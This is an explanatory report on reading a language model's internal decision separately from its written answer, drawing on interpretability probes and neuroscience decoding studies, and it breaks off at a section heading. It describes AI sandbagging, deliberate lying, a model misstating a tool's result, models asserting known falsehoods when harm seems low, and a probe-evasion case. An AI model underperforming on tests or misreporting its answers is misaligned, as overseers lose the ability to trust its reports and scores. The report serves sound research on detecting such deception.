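# Reading an AI system's internal decision separately from its reported answer

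## How a decision and the report of it can differ

People usually find out what a large language model has concluded by reading its written answer, which is its *report*. Before and during the writing, the model's internal state may favour one possible answer over the others. That favoured answer is the model's *internal decision* at that moment, whether or not it appears in the text. The report and the internal decision presumably agree most of the time. When they differ, the model is *misreporting*, and someone who sees only the text may be unable to tell.

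Neuroscientists have long worked on a version of this problem. They record brain activity while an animal or person makes a choice, then fit a *decoder*, a rule that predicts the choice from the recording. With a good decoder, they can predict the choice before the eye or hand moves to report it. Researchers now try the same with language models, partly because a model might deliberately answer a safety test wrongly while the right answer could still be decoded from its internal activity.

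### Answer thrashing and choice blindness

The training of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 produced an unusually clear example of a gap between a decision and the report of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its safety tests, reproduces part of the model's reasoning about the area of a triangle. The model works out more than once that −½S = −12, so S = 24, but keeps writing 48 when it states the answer. It writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident," and later blames a demon. The final response derives S = 24 correctly and then gives the area as 48 cm². Anthropic calls this behaviour *answer thrashing*.

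Anthropic attributed the answer 48 to a wrong answer key. For this problem, training had rewarded 48 more highly than the correct 24, so the model seems to have memorised 48, which then competed with the calculation. Two internal measurements fit this explanation. An attribution graph, which traces the internal components that contributed to an output, linked the written "48" to a component that promotes writing 48 and was already active while the model processed the problem statement. A version of the model trained to describe internal activity in words produced "the standard answer is 48" for a point in that statement.

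Anthropic later broadened the explanation in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Thrashing also occurred on text such as variable names in code, which a mislabelled answer does not explain, so the cause may be memorised sequences more generally. Anthropic estimated that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, with about 70% fewer cases than in Opus 4.6. The model recovers in most cases.

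The triangle case is easy to spot only because the model wrote out its working. If it had printed only 48, the answer would have looked like an ordinary mistake.

People can also report a decision that differs from the one they made, without noticing. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants caught the swap at the time in 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Including every later sign of suspicion raised the figure to at most 26%. In the remaining trials, participants defended a choice they had not made, as confidently and in as much detail as they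 defended real ones. Some cited features that only the wrong face had. The researchers named the effect *choice blindness*. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had confirmed that the participants were not simply too shy to object.

The effect also extends beyond faces. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot responses and then justify the choice, but sometimes showed them the rejected response as their pick. They missed 91% of the swaps, though Wu acknowledges that some may have noticed the switch without saying so. Wu also falsely told fifteen language models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, but some could do so only because they could reread their earlier reasoning. When the first reply contained only a choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's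 acceptance of the false statements rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the original experiment could show a mismatch because the experimenters had a record of the choice that did not depend on the participant's later account. The participant had pointed to their choice, and nobody had reason to doubt that gesture. When a model gives a false answer from the start, there is no earlier honest behaviour to compare it with, so the independent record would have to come from inside the model.

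### Three sources of a gap

A decision and the report of it can differ because of timing alone, since the decision often forms first and can change before the report. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple decoder to predict whether a model would call an external tool, and in some cases it succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. If such a model then reasoned its way to the other option, the early reading would differ from the final action, but the model would not have misled anyone. Choice blindness is a loosely related case, since the participants' accounts drew on information they received after choosing. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2021 study by Rebouillat and colleagues, who used a brain-computer interface and found that false feedback swayed people's reports more when the internal evidence for their decision was weak.

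A decision and its report can also differ because of a fault in the output channel. Answer thrashing is an example, at least if 24 counts as the decision. Anthropic found a subtler case when it gave Opus 4.6 a rigged tool that returned 492 for a calculation whose correct result was 491. The model stated that the tool had returned 491. The first analysis found internal components associated with deception, so the researchers checked whether the model was lying. The attribution graph indicated that the model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and used that result instead of the tool's when it wrote its reply. Deception-related components did become active just after the model had written 491, which complicates using them to detect lies. Anthropic's interpretation is that the model recognised the statement as false after writing it.

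The last source of difference is deliberate misreporting, in which the system settles on one answer but gives another because it serves some goal. On a test, this is called *sandbagging*, or deliberately scoring below one's ability. Anthropic is particularly worried that a model could tell when testers are checking for a dangerous capability, underperform, and so avoid scrutiny or new safeguards. Lying is the broader act of asserting something one believes is false in order to mislead.

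Only deliberate misreporting should count as sandbagging or lying. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. An observer who counts deceptions from the transcripts alone will find a rate of 25%, yet the system never stays silent in order to mislead anyone. Mismatches caused by a change of mind or a faulty output are also not deliberate, because they would have arisen whether or not anyone stood to be deceived. They also call for a different remedy, since a developer can tolerate or repair an occasional fault, but sandbagging makes a model's test scores worthless as evidence of what it can do.

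It is hard to say how often deployed models deliberately misreport. Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6 snapshots and found no explicit sandbagging, but conceded that this check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that is never put into words. Its monitoring of the later Claude Mythos 5.1 also found none. However, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low.

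### What researchers can record

Recordings of brain activity are always partial. Electrodes in the cortex pick up the electrical pulses of a handful to a few thousand of the billions of neurons in a human brain, while electrodes on the scalp pick up only the summed signal of large populations of neurons. Trials also never repeat exactly.

Most large language models are transformers, whose internal activity can be recorded completely. A transformer cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of *layers*, each of which updates it, partly with information from earlier tokens. The numbers computed between input and output are the *activations*. In an example Šekrst and Geld recount, a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Some of its activations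 represent Texas, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers replaced that activity with the activity for California, a cleaner edit than anyone can make in a brain, and the model answered "Sacramento".

After the last layer, the model computes a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary, a score that is higher for tokens more likely to come next. Suppose the logits for "24" and "48" are 2 and 1, and every other token has negligible probability. Their difference, the *logit margin*, is 1. This equals the log odds of 24 over 48, so the probabilities are e/(1 + e) ≈ 73% for 24 and 27% for 48. A separate step then picks the token. If that step always takes the highest score, the model writes 24. If it samples according to the probabilities, the model writes 48 about 27% of the time, even though 24 has the higher score every time. Shkolnikov warns against mistaking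 this kind of chance result for a preference.

A *linear decoder*, which people who work on language models usually call a *probe*, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

With two activations of 0.9 and 0.3, weights of 2 and −1, and b = 0, the sum is 1.5. If we read this as log odds, the probability of one option is about 82%. Real probes do the same calculation with thousands of activations, and researchers fit the weights using examples for which they already have a label for the decision.

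The usual measure of a detector is its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four true–false pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold between yes and no, so a model can have a high AUC and still answer badly. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, that answered YES to nearly everything on a yes-or-no task, even though its logit margins separated the two kinds of case with an AUC of 0.91. The scores contained the information, but the answers didn't reflect it because the threshold was badly placed.

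A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. For example, a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm will typically write that the hypotenuse is √(25 + 144) = 13 and then add the sides to get 30. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* and argue against treating such text as a transcript of the computation. A model may write 16 for the hypotenuse and then use the correct value, 13, without mentioning the error, so it must have done some of the computation without writing it down.

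*Forced answering* cuts the reasoning off partway and requires an answer. In the triangle problem, a researcher might stop the model before it has written 13 and demand the perimeter. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this at successive points in the reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. On questions that mostly need recall, the forced answer matched the eventual one with high accuracy from the beginning, well before a second model reading the text could predict the answer. On graduate-level science questions, the forced answers and the second model's guesses both started near chance and improved roughly together. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the forced answer of a model that forecasts events matched its usual, unforced answer on 67% of questions. A forced answer is still a report, and the demand for it adds text that changes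 the state the researcher wanted to read.

### The argument in four premises

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer and researchers suspect that it had settled on the right one. To establish this from its activations, they need an argument along these lines:

1. The system settles on an answer internally.
2. A decoder can recover that answer from recordings of internal activity.
3. The decoder reads the decision, and not the response that the system is about to give.
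4. A gap between the decoded answer and the reported answer indicates misreporting.

The first premise can be false, because the model may not have made a decision at all. Shkolnikov describes a game in which the user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". Asked later for the number, the model gives one, say 7. If the game is repeated with all randomness switched off until that last reply, the model's state before the final question is identical in every run, yet different runs can end in different numbers. The model had therefore not already chosen the number it gave in each run, so there was no decision for the answer to misreport. Answer thrashing raises the opposite difficulty, since both 24 and 48 were influencing the model at once. The fact that 24 is correct is not evidence that the model had settled on it.

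The second premise depends heavily on which decoder is used and when it is applied. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes barely beat chance when predicting the final answer from a single token in the middle of the reasoning, but a probe that pooled activations across many tokens succeeded. A decoder's failure therefore does not show that there was nothing to decode. In other cases, there may be nothing to decode yet. In *Why2Speak* (2026), the AUC of probes for a model's decision stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of its reasoning, about the same as predicting from the text alone, and then rose to 0.976 at the end.

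That late jump could mean that the decision forms late, but *Why2Speak* points out another possible explanation, which is that activations recorded after the reasoning may carry information copied from the text the model has just written. This casts doubt on the third premise, which seems the hardest of the four to establish. The component that promoted writing 48 was active before any reasoning and correctly predicted the final answer. A decoder built on it would predict the answer to that problem but miss the 24 entirely. Worse, a decoder that tracks the coming response will always agree with the report, so it would find no difference between decision and report even in a model that lied constantly.

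If the first three premises hold, and the decoded answer and the report concern the same moment, the fourth is nearly true by definition. In practice, decoders make errors, and when the report is accurate, a decoder error looks like a misreport. If a model misreports its decision on 1% of two-option questions and the decoder is independently wrong on 5%, the decoder will disagree with the report on about 5.9% of questions, and only about one in six of those disagreements will be a real misreport.

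Even a real difference between a model's decision and its report may be an output fault. To call it a lie, researchers need evidence that the model favoured the false statement because of what it would achieve. Shkolnikov's test, which again uses the inside trader, compares how strongly the model favours denying a trade it made with how strongly it favours admitting a trade it never made. Both statements are false, but only the denial protects the model's gains, so a model that favours both equally is unreliable rather than lying.

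## Training a decoder when the report may be false

Researchers fit a decoder's weights to labelled examples, and the label is normally the report, such as the button a person pressed or the answer a model wrote. If the reports are false, the decoder will learn to predict the false reports instead of the decisions. Anyone who suspects a model of misreporting needs another source of labels, or at least some examples where there is no reason to doubt the report.

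### Forced choices in monkeys

Neuroscientists face a version of this problem even when no one is misreporting. When a monkey reaches for one of two targets, the reach shows which one it had chosen by then, but not which it favoured half a second earlier. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* by training their decoder on trials in which the monkey had only one option.

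In their task, a monkey touched a spot in the middle of a screen and then saw two targets and four barriers. After a delay of up to a second, a cue signalled that it could reach around the barriers to either target, and both earned the same reward. Two of the barriers varied in length, which made the target near them easy to reach, hard to reach or inaccessible. The choice was *free* if the monkey could reach both targets and *forced* if one was inaccessible. The monkeys hardly ever reached for a blocked target, so the researchers could label each moment of a forced trial by assuming that the animal was planning to reach the open target for nearly the whole delay.

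The recordings came from two monkeys, with 96 electrodes in each of two brain areas that prepare and produce movements, the dorsal premotor cortex and the primary motor cortex. Each of the seven datasets contained 96 to 196 signals, some from single neurons and some from small groups of neurons.

Their decoder used the same kind of weighted sum as a language-model probe, with firing rates in place of activations, and recalculated it throughout the delay. The output of such a decoder is the *decision variable*:

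DV(t) = w₁r₁(t) + w₂r₂(t) + … + b

Here r₁(t) is the firing rate of neuron 1 at time t, and the weights and the constant b stay fixed. Suppose DV is the log odds of left over right, the weights of two neurons are 0.2 and −0.1, and b = −1. Early in the delay the neurons fire at 5 and 20 spikes per second, so DV = 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, and the probability of left is 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 12%. Later they fire at 25 and 10 spikes per second, so DV = 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, and the probability of left is about 95%. With fixed weights, this switch must come from the firing rates. The decoder has detected a *change of mind*, a switch of the internal decision before the report.

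Kaufman and colleagues used a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates the two groups of trials by the widest margin. Their decision variable was the distance from that boundary rather than the log odds, but its sign still indicates which target the activity favours.

Shortly before the movement began, the decoder's output matched the coming reach on 99% of forced trials for one monkey and 94% for the other. On free trials, which were not used in training, it matched 96% and 88% of the time in the larger datasets, and 80% of the time in two smaller ones. Retraining the decoder on free trials did not improve these results, so the forced trials seem to have been an adequate substitute.

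On most free trials, the activity moved quickly towards one target and stayed there. On 13% of them, the monkey *vacillated*, meaning that the decoder clearly favoured one target and later clearly favoured the other. To count as clearly favouring a target, the decoder's output had to be at least ten times as likely under that choice as under the other. Only 2% of forced trials met this criterion, which gives a rough estimate of the decoder's false alarm rate. Indecision, a delay in forming any clear plan, appeared in just one of the seven datasets. When that monkey had to move immediately, it typically took 56 milliseconds longer with two open targets than with one, and its slow trials tended to be those in which the decoder had initially favoured the target the monkey did not choose.

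The monkey made no report in the middle of the delay, so the researchers checked the decoder's readings from that period indirectly. The cue could come at any time, so trials with short delays showed what the monkey would have done if interrupted early, and the decoder reached its full accuracy within about 250 milliseconds of the barriers appearing. They also moved barriers during the delay. When a blocked target opened up, the decoder showed a large swing on 40% of trials in which the monkey then switched to it, and on 5% of trials in which the monkey stuck with the original target.

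Even with forced choices, the decoder could be reading either the monkey's decision or its planned movement, because the two always agree on a forced trial. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the decision itself may happen elsewhere in the brain.

### Training on truthful answers

For a language model, the nearest thing to a forced choice is a situation in which the model answers truthfully and the researchers know the right answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the first digit of Bob's sums is one too high, so a model given a prompt containing "Bob" should accept 21 + 34 = 65 and reject 21 + 34 = 55. They trained 96 of these quirky models, one for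 each combination of eight base models and twelve tasks.

They then trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. But Alice's prompts don't determine what the probe should learn. Suppose a model's activations contain two numbers: t, which is +1 if "True" is the correct answer and −1 if it isn't, and o, which is +1 if the model is about to write "True" and −1 if it isn't. On Alice's prompts t and o are always equal, so probes that calculate 2t, 2o or t + o all fit equally well, however much of her data is used. If the model is then given a correct sum with Bob's name attached, t = 1 and o = −1, and the three probes output log odds of 2, −2 and 0, or probabilities of 88%, 12% and 50% for "True".

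Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. A harder test used only easy questions for training and only hard ones for testing. The best probes had an average AUC of 0.79 on this test, about three-quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 (probes trained to predict Bob's answers) to the ceiling of 0.87 (probes trained on the truth in Alice's contexts). Probes on later layers were less reliable and sometimes followed what the model was about to write.

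This result has held up in newer models. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, told eight models from five families to answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. Dingeto built the probe from questions that a model had answered correctly when it had no reason to hide anything. The probe's direction was the average difference between the activations for the right option and those for the wrong ones. When the models were answering wrongly on purpose, the option that scored highest along this direction was correct 70% to 87% of the time. On questions whose answers the models did not know, it was correct 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

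Dingeto also shows that a probe can score well by predicting the model's answer and reversing it. This works when there are only two options and the model is deliberately wrong, because the option it doesn't choose must be correct. A probe trained on such trials scored 0.985 this way, but it fell to chance when Dingeto trained it on honest trials and tested it on dishonest ones. Using four options also helps, since knowing that a model will write B does not reveal whether A, C or D is correct.

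It is still unclear whether models like Bob's hold the right answer while giving the wrong one. *Model organisms* are models that researchers train to show some behaviour, so that they know the truth when they test a detector. *Did you lie*, an evaluation of lie detectors, requires evidence that the model believes the opposite of what it writes, and concludes that most existing trained model organisms do not meet this requirement. If a probe fails on such a model, the result is hard to interpret, because training might have changed the model's decision along with its answer. A success is easier to interpret, since the correct answer must have been recoverable from somewhere.

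### Searching for truth without labels

Burns and colleagues had earlier tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. As Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) explain in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, it takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two versions, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It subtracts the average activations of each group, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves count for less. Then it trains a probe to assign each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, while minimising

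[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises probabilities near 0.5, so the loss can be computed without knowing the correct answer. If the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it outputs 0.5 for both, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one option. In the most relevant test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This didn't affect most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS applied to the same model stayed at about 83%, so it seemed to be detecting something other than the answer the model was about to give.

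However, a CCS probe does not have to track truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can give a perfect CCS score. For example, a probe could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" whenever a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse whenever it has an odd number. The two probabilities always add up to one, and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

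The proof shows that such probes can exist but not that training will find them, so the researchers also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and applied CCS to a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, and many of them perfectly separated reviews ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic version, the prompt stated what a character named Alice thought of the film, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for a model's own decision, because a language model can be expected to represent what other people think.

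In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS on simple factual sentences and their negations. It scored between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score, and it had often just learned which sentences contained a "not". Probes trained with labels classified about 82% of scientific statements correctly, but only about 40% of the negated versions, which is worse than guessing. Adding more training data, including some negations, raised accuracy on the negated versions to between 53% and 60%.

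Herrmann and Levinstein explain that a probe learns to predict the label, and many properties go along with the label in any given dataset. A probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" would do as well as one that tracks "true" on nearly any list of facts that researchers can confidently label. Checking for logical consistency can't rule out the first probe, because the probabilities that a statement is and isn't "true and commonly believed" also add up to one. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they later argued that accuracy alone does not identify a belief.

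Later work has mostly supported the criticism of CCS. In the quirky models, it recovered 54% of the gap on hard questions, compared with 75% for the best supervised probe. Training it on all the unlabelled data, which should have been its main advantage, reduced this to 15%. However, CCS rarely tracked the model's written answer, as supervised probes on late layers sometimes did. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which tries to fix the method, attributes the problem to the assumption that knowledge will be the most prominent feature left after the "Yes" and "No" wording is accounted for.

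Pessimism about supervised probes now looks overdone. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, on a broad multiple-choice exam given to Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better than probes trained on questions from the exam itself, so they must have learned something that carries over. Dingeto's results point the same way. But neither result rules out that the probes track "true and commonly believed", because the right answer to an exam question is usually both. Dingeto argues that comparing the options within each question prevents the probe from picking up whatever is most prominent. The comparison does remove anything that all the options share, but an opinion attributed to Alice would still favour one option, so I think this part of the objection survives.

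### Four things a probe can predict

So far this report has mainly contrasted the true answer with the answer the model is about to give. Researchers also train probes to predict whether the coming answer will be correct, and whether the model is lying. The table gives the right output for each kind of probe in three situations, using the question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?", to which the true answer is yes.

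| What the probe predicts | Model favours yes, writes yes | Model favours yes, writes no to mislead | Model wrongly favours no, writes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The coming answer | Yes | No | No |
| Whether the coming answer will be correct | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Whether the model is lying | Not lying | Lying | Not lying |

The internal decision is yes, yes and no, which matches none of the rows. A probe for the true answer comes closest, but it matches the decision only on questions the model can answer. In the last column, a probe that outputs "no" has read the decision correctly, but a researcher who scores it against the facts will count an error. This is why Dingeto fits the probe only to questions that the model can answer.

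In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded six models' activations at the last token of a question, before the models had written anything, and trained probes to predict whether the answer would be correct. After training on trivia, the probes had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.83 on new trivia questions and 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in, but only 0.50 to 0.60 on mathematical word problems.

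The probe's success on factual questions doesn't show that the models had already chosen their answers. The probe might predict success on the question about Canberra without containing any information about whether the answer is yes or no, just as a student can expect to do well on a geography question before working out the answer. When models replied "I don't know", their scores were at the very low end, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the probe may be measuring confidence. The poor result on word problems doesn't show that models decide late on those either, since a model could settle on an answer early and be unable to tell whether it is right.

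Esakkiraja and colleagues used a probe to predict tool calls before the model did any reasoning. The probe's target was the coming action, so its success doesn't show whether that action was correct or honest.

Lying is harder to identify because it depends on both the decision and the report. A false answer may be an honest mistake, so *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first checks that a model holds a consistent belief across several related questions. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models could reliably mislead without stating anything false, which a probe for false statements is not designed to catch. *Did you lie* reports that activation-based lie detectors do much worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie, but the correct answer may still be readable in the trained models.

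### Choosing the layer, the token and the test questions

A probe normally reads one layer at one token, and its results can depend on which are chosen. Early layers tend to contain little information about the answer, while late ones increasingly reflect the word the model is about to write. In one 43-layer model that Dingeto tested, the probe found the hidden answer 85% of the time at layer 24 but did little better than its baseline near the first and last layers. Levinstein and Herrmann used only the last layer and the fourth- and eighth-last layers of a 60-layer model, which may have contributed to their poor results. That explanation doesn't apply to the banana experiment, which used layer 30 of 80.

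Mallen and colleagues suggest choosing the earliest layer that achieves at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over chance. If the best AUC on Alice's prompts is 0.90, which is 0.40 above chance, the chosen layer is the first to reach 0.88. This rule can be applied without examples of false answers, which is useful because a researcher auditing a real model won't have any with reliable labels.

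The choice of token matters because information in these models flows only forwards, so the first token of an answer option carries nothing about the words that follow it. Dingeto's probe was right 85% of the time when it read the last token of each option, 79% when it averaged over all the option's tokens and 53% when it read the first. A probe that reads too late may pick up text that the model has already written. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided this by stopping at the end of the question.

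Trying many layers also makes it more likely that the best probe scores well by chance. Suppose someone tests 40 useless probes on 100 two-option questions. Each will get about 50 right, but if their errors are independent, the best will get about 61. Probes on real layers don't make independent errors, so the effect is smaller, but the search often covers more than layers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a search over every layer combined with ten different instructions, for hundreds of candidates in total. Whichever candidate scores best needs to be tested again on questions that weren't used to choose it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions just for choosing the layer, and used others to train and test the probe.

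Testing on fresh questions of the same kind is not always enough. The same study included a predictor that used only the text of each question. On trivia, it beat the probe for five of the six models, presumably because it had learned which sorts of question are difficult. On the questions about cities, the probe did better every time. A researcher who had tested only on trivia would have concluded that the activations added almost nothing.

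Linear probes need few training examples. Dingeto got 82% accuracy after fitting the direction to ten questions, and *No Answer Needed* reports robust performance from 160. Researchers can therefore discard any training question whose label they doubt and still have plenty left for testing. Testing a probe on the questions used to fit it can reverse a conclusion. Dingeto had earlier reported that a fixed probe still worked on a model trained to evade it, but retracted this because the test had included data used to fit the probe. On separate questions, the probe did no better than it would on questions the model could not answer.

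## Separating the decision from preparation of the response

The decoder that Kaufman and colleagues trained could not separate a monkey's decision from its planned reach. This hardly mattered in their task, because the monkey was choosing between reaches, but it matters much more when a movement only reports a decision about something else. If people always press the left button to report that a patch of dots is drifting downwards, a decoder trained on their presses may predict "down" very accurately while detecting only the preparation to press that button.

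### Varying the link between choice and response

The usual remedy is to change which response stands for which choice from trial to trial, and to reveal this *mapping* only after the choice.

Suppose a person looks at 200 checkerboards, judges half of them to be mostly red and half mostly green, and reports each judgement by reaching left or right. If red always means left, a decoder that detects only the planned reach will get the colour right 200 times out of 200. Now suppose the mapping varies and the trials come out like this:

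| | Reaches left | Reaches right |
|---|---|---|
| Decides red | 50 | 50 |
| Decides green | 50 | 50 |

The same decoder still outputs "red" whenever it detects a leftward plan. It is correct on the 50 red trials that end in a leftward reach and the 50 green trials that end in a rightward one, so its accuracy is 100 out of 200, which is chance. A decoder of the colour judgement itself would be as accurate as before.

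Experimenters control the mapping but not the choices, so real counts are rarely this even. With 60, 40, 40 and 60 trials in the four cells, the reach decoder would score 60%, which could easily be mistaken for a weak decision signal. Discarding 20 random trials from each of the larger cells returns the score to 50%.

Varying the mapping is not quite enough if people know it in advance. A flexible decoder could combine a plan to go left with the rule "red means left" to infer red, without detecting any trace of the judgement itself. Revealing the mapping late prevents this during the wait, because the person does not yet have a rule or a plan.

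### Premotor and prefrontal neurons in monkeys

Wang, Montanède and colleagues (2019), in *Macaque dorsal premotor cortex exhibits decision-related activity only when specific stimulus–response associations*, applied this remedy to one of the areas that Kaufman and colleagues had recorded from. Two monkeys had to judge which of two colours dominated a checkerboard and touch the target of that colour. The targets swapped colours at random. In the usual version of the task, the targets appeared before the checkerboard, so the monkey could turn its judgement directly into a reach. In the reversed version, the checkerboard came first, so for at least half a second the monkey could judge the colour but couldn't know where to reach.

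The researchers recorded about 600 signals in the reversed version, most of them from single neurons. While the monkeys saw only the checkerboard, almost none of these signals varied with its dominant colour or with the colour the monkey later chose. Soon after the coloured targets appeared, many of the signals varied with the direction of the upcoming reach.

This would mean little if the monkeys had put off deciding until they saw the targets, but one of them evidently hadn't. On the hardest boards in the reversed version, it began to move 350 milliseconds after the targets appeared, compared with 583 milliseconds after the checkerboard in the usual version. It was also only about 45 milliseconds slower than on easy boards, so it must have done most of its deliberation before the targets appeared. The other monkey, however, became slower in the reversed version, and it needed a colour imbalance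 of about 42% to perform as well as it had with 10% in the usual version. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised something about the checkerboard and left much of the decision for later. The best evidence for a colour decision that premotor neurons did not signal therefore comes from one animal.

A decoder trained on premotor activity in the usual version of the task would have predicted the monkeys' colour choices well in that version, but it would have failed in the reversed version, where a separate reading was most useful. The same limitation may apply to other work in this area, including a 2021 experiment in which Peixoto and colleagues decoded monkeys' decisions as they formed.

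Neurons further forward in the brain behave differently. In *Abstract deliberation by visuomotor neurons in prefrontal cortex* (Charlton and Goris, 2024), two monkeys judged whether a striped pattern tilted clockwise or counterclockwise, then looked at whichever of two targets had the matching tilt. The targets appeared before the pattern, on randomly chosen sides, so the monkeys could have treated the task as a choice between two eye movements.

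The researchers computed two decision variables from the same neurons, one for the tilt judgement and one for the eye movement. The tilt variable began to rise within 150 milliseconds of the pattern appearing, on average well before the eye-movement variable did. When they fitted a model to the average path for each combination of judgement and eye movement in each session, tilt came first in 55 of 64 paths for one monkey and 33 of 52 for the other. Unlike the eye-movement variable, the tilt variable also grew with the strength of the evidence and shifted with the monkey's expectations, as a decision should.

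Many of the neurons carried both signals, so the researchers had to separate the signals by weighting the same cells differently, rather than by picking different cells. With two neurons, for example, the tilt judgement might raise both firing rates together, while the eye movement raises one and lowers the other. Adding the rates then gives the judgement, subtracting them gives the movement, and a change in either signal doesn't affect the other result. Neuroscientists call such signals *orthogonal* because their directions are at right angles, and in these recordings the angle stayed close to 90 degrees.

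### Choice signals in human recordings

In *Abstract perceptual choice signals during action-linked decisions in the human brain*, Sandhaeger, Omejc and colleagues (2023) looked across the whole brain for a choice signal separate from response preparation. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of large groups of neurons with sensors around the head. The 33 participants watched moving dots for two seconds, decided whether some of them were drifting downwards together, and answered yes or no with the left or right hand. A cue showed which hand meant yes, before the dots on half of the trials and after them on the other half. Accuracy was similar in the two conditions, at 74% and 73%.

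The researchers made the dots hard to judge, so that each person would sometimes give different answers to the same display. Without those errors, a decoder of "yes" could have been detecting downward motion instead. They fitted one statistical model to the stimulus, the choice, the mapping and the hand together, rather than discarding trials to balance the counts, and measured what the choice explained beyond the other three. This method needs some trials of every combination, and 26 participants had enough.

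A choice signal appeared while the dots were on the screen, whether or not people knew which hand they would use. A decoder trained on one kind of trial also worked on the other, about as well as expected if the two patterns were identical. The signal had almost nothing in common with the pattern that distinguished left from right presses, and it was stronger when people were confident or correct. MEG is too coarse to prove that the same neurons were responsible in both conditions, as Sandhaeger and colleagues acknowledge. But the results do show that people form a readable choice signal even when they could have planned the movement immediately.

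People may keep a choice separate from the response only because the experimenter keeps changing which button goes with which choice. Quinn, Sandhaeger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Abstract choice representations during stable choice-response associations* by keeping the mapping fixed for blocks of 96 trials. They still found a choice signal that the button press could not explain, although this time it overlapped slightly with the response signal. Their analysis required the mapping to change between blocks, so an experiment of this kind can't show what happens when it never changes.

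Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, asked people in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks blood oxygen, to decide secretly whether to add or subtract two numbers. The numbers appeared only after a delay, so until then nobody could start calculating or prepare an answer. From activity during the delay, the researchers identified the chosen operation about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, according to the Max Planck Society's *Revealing secret intentions in the brain* (2007). The front middle part of the prefrontal cortex gave the most reliable readings, while a region further back was more informative once people were calculating. Of all these experiments, this one is perhaps the closest to reading a secret decision, though the participants had no reason to hide it and later acted on it.

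### Why the premotor findings disagree

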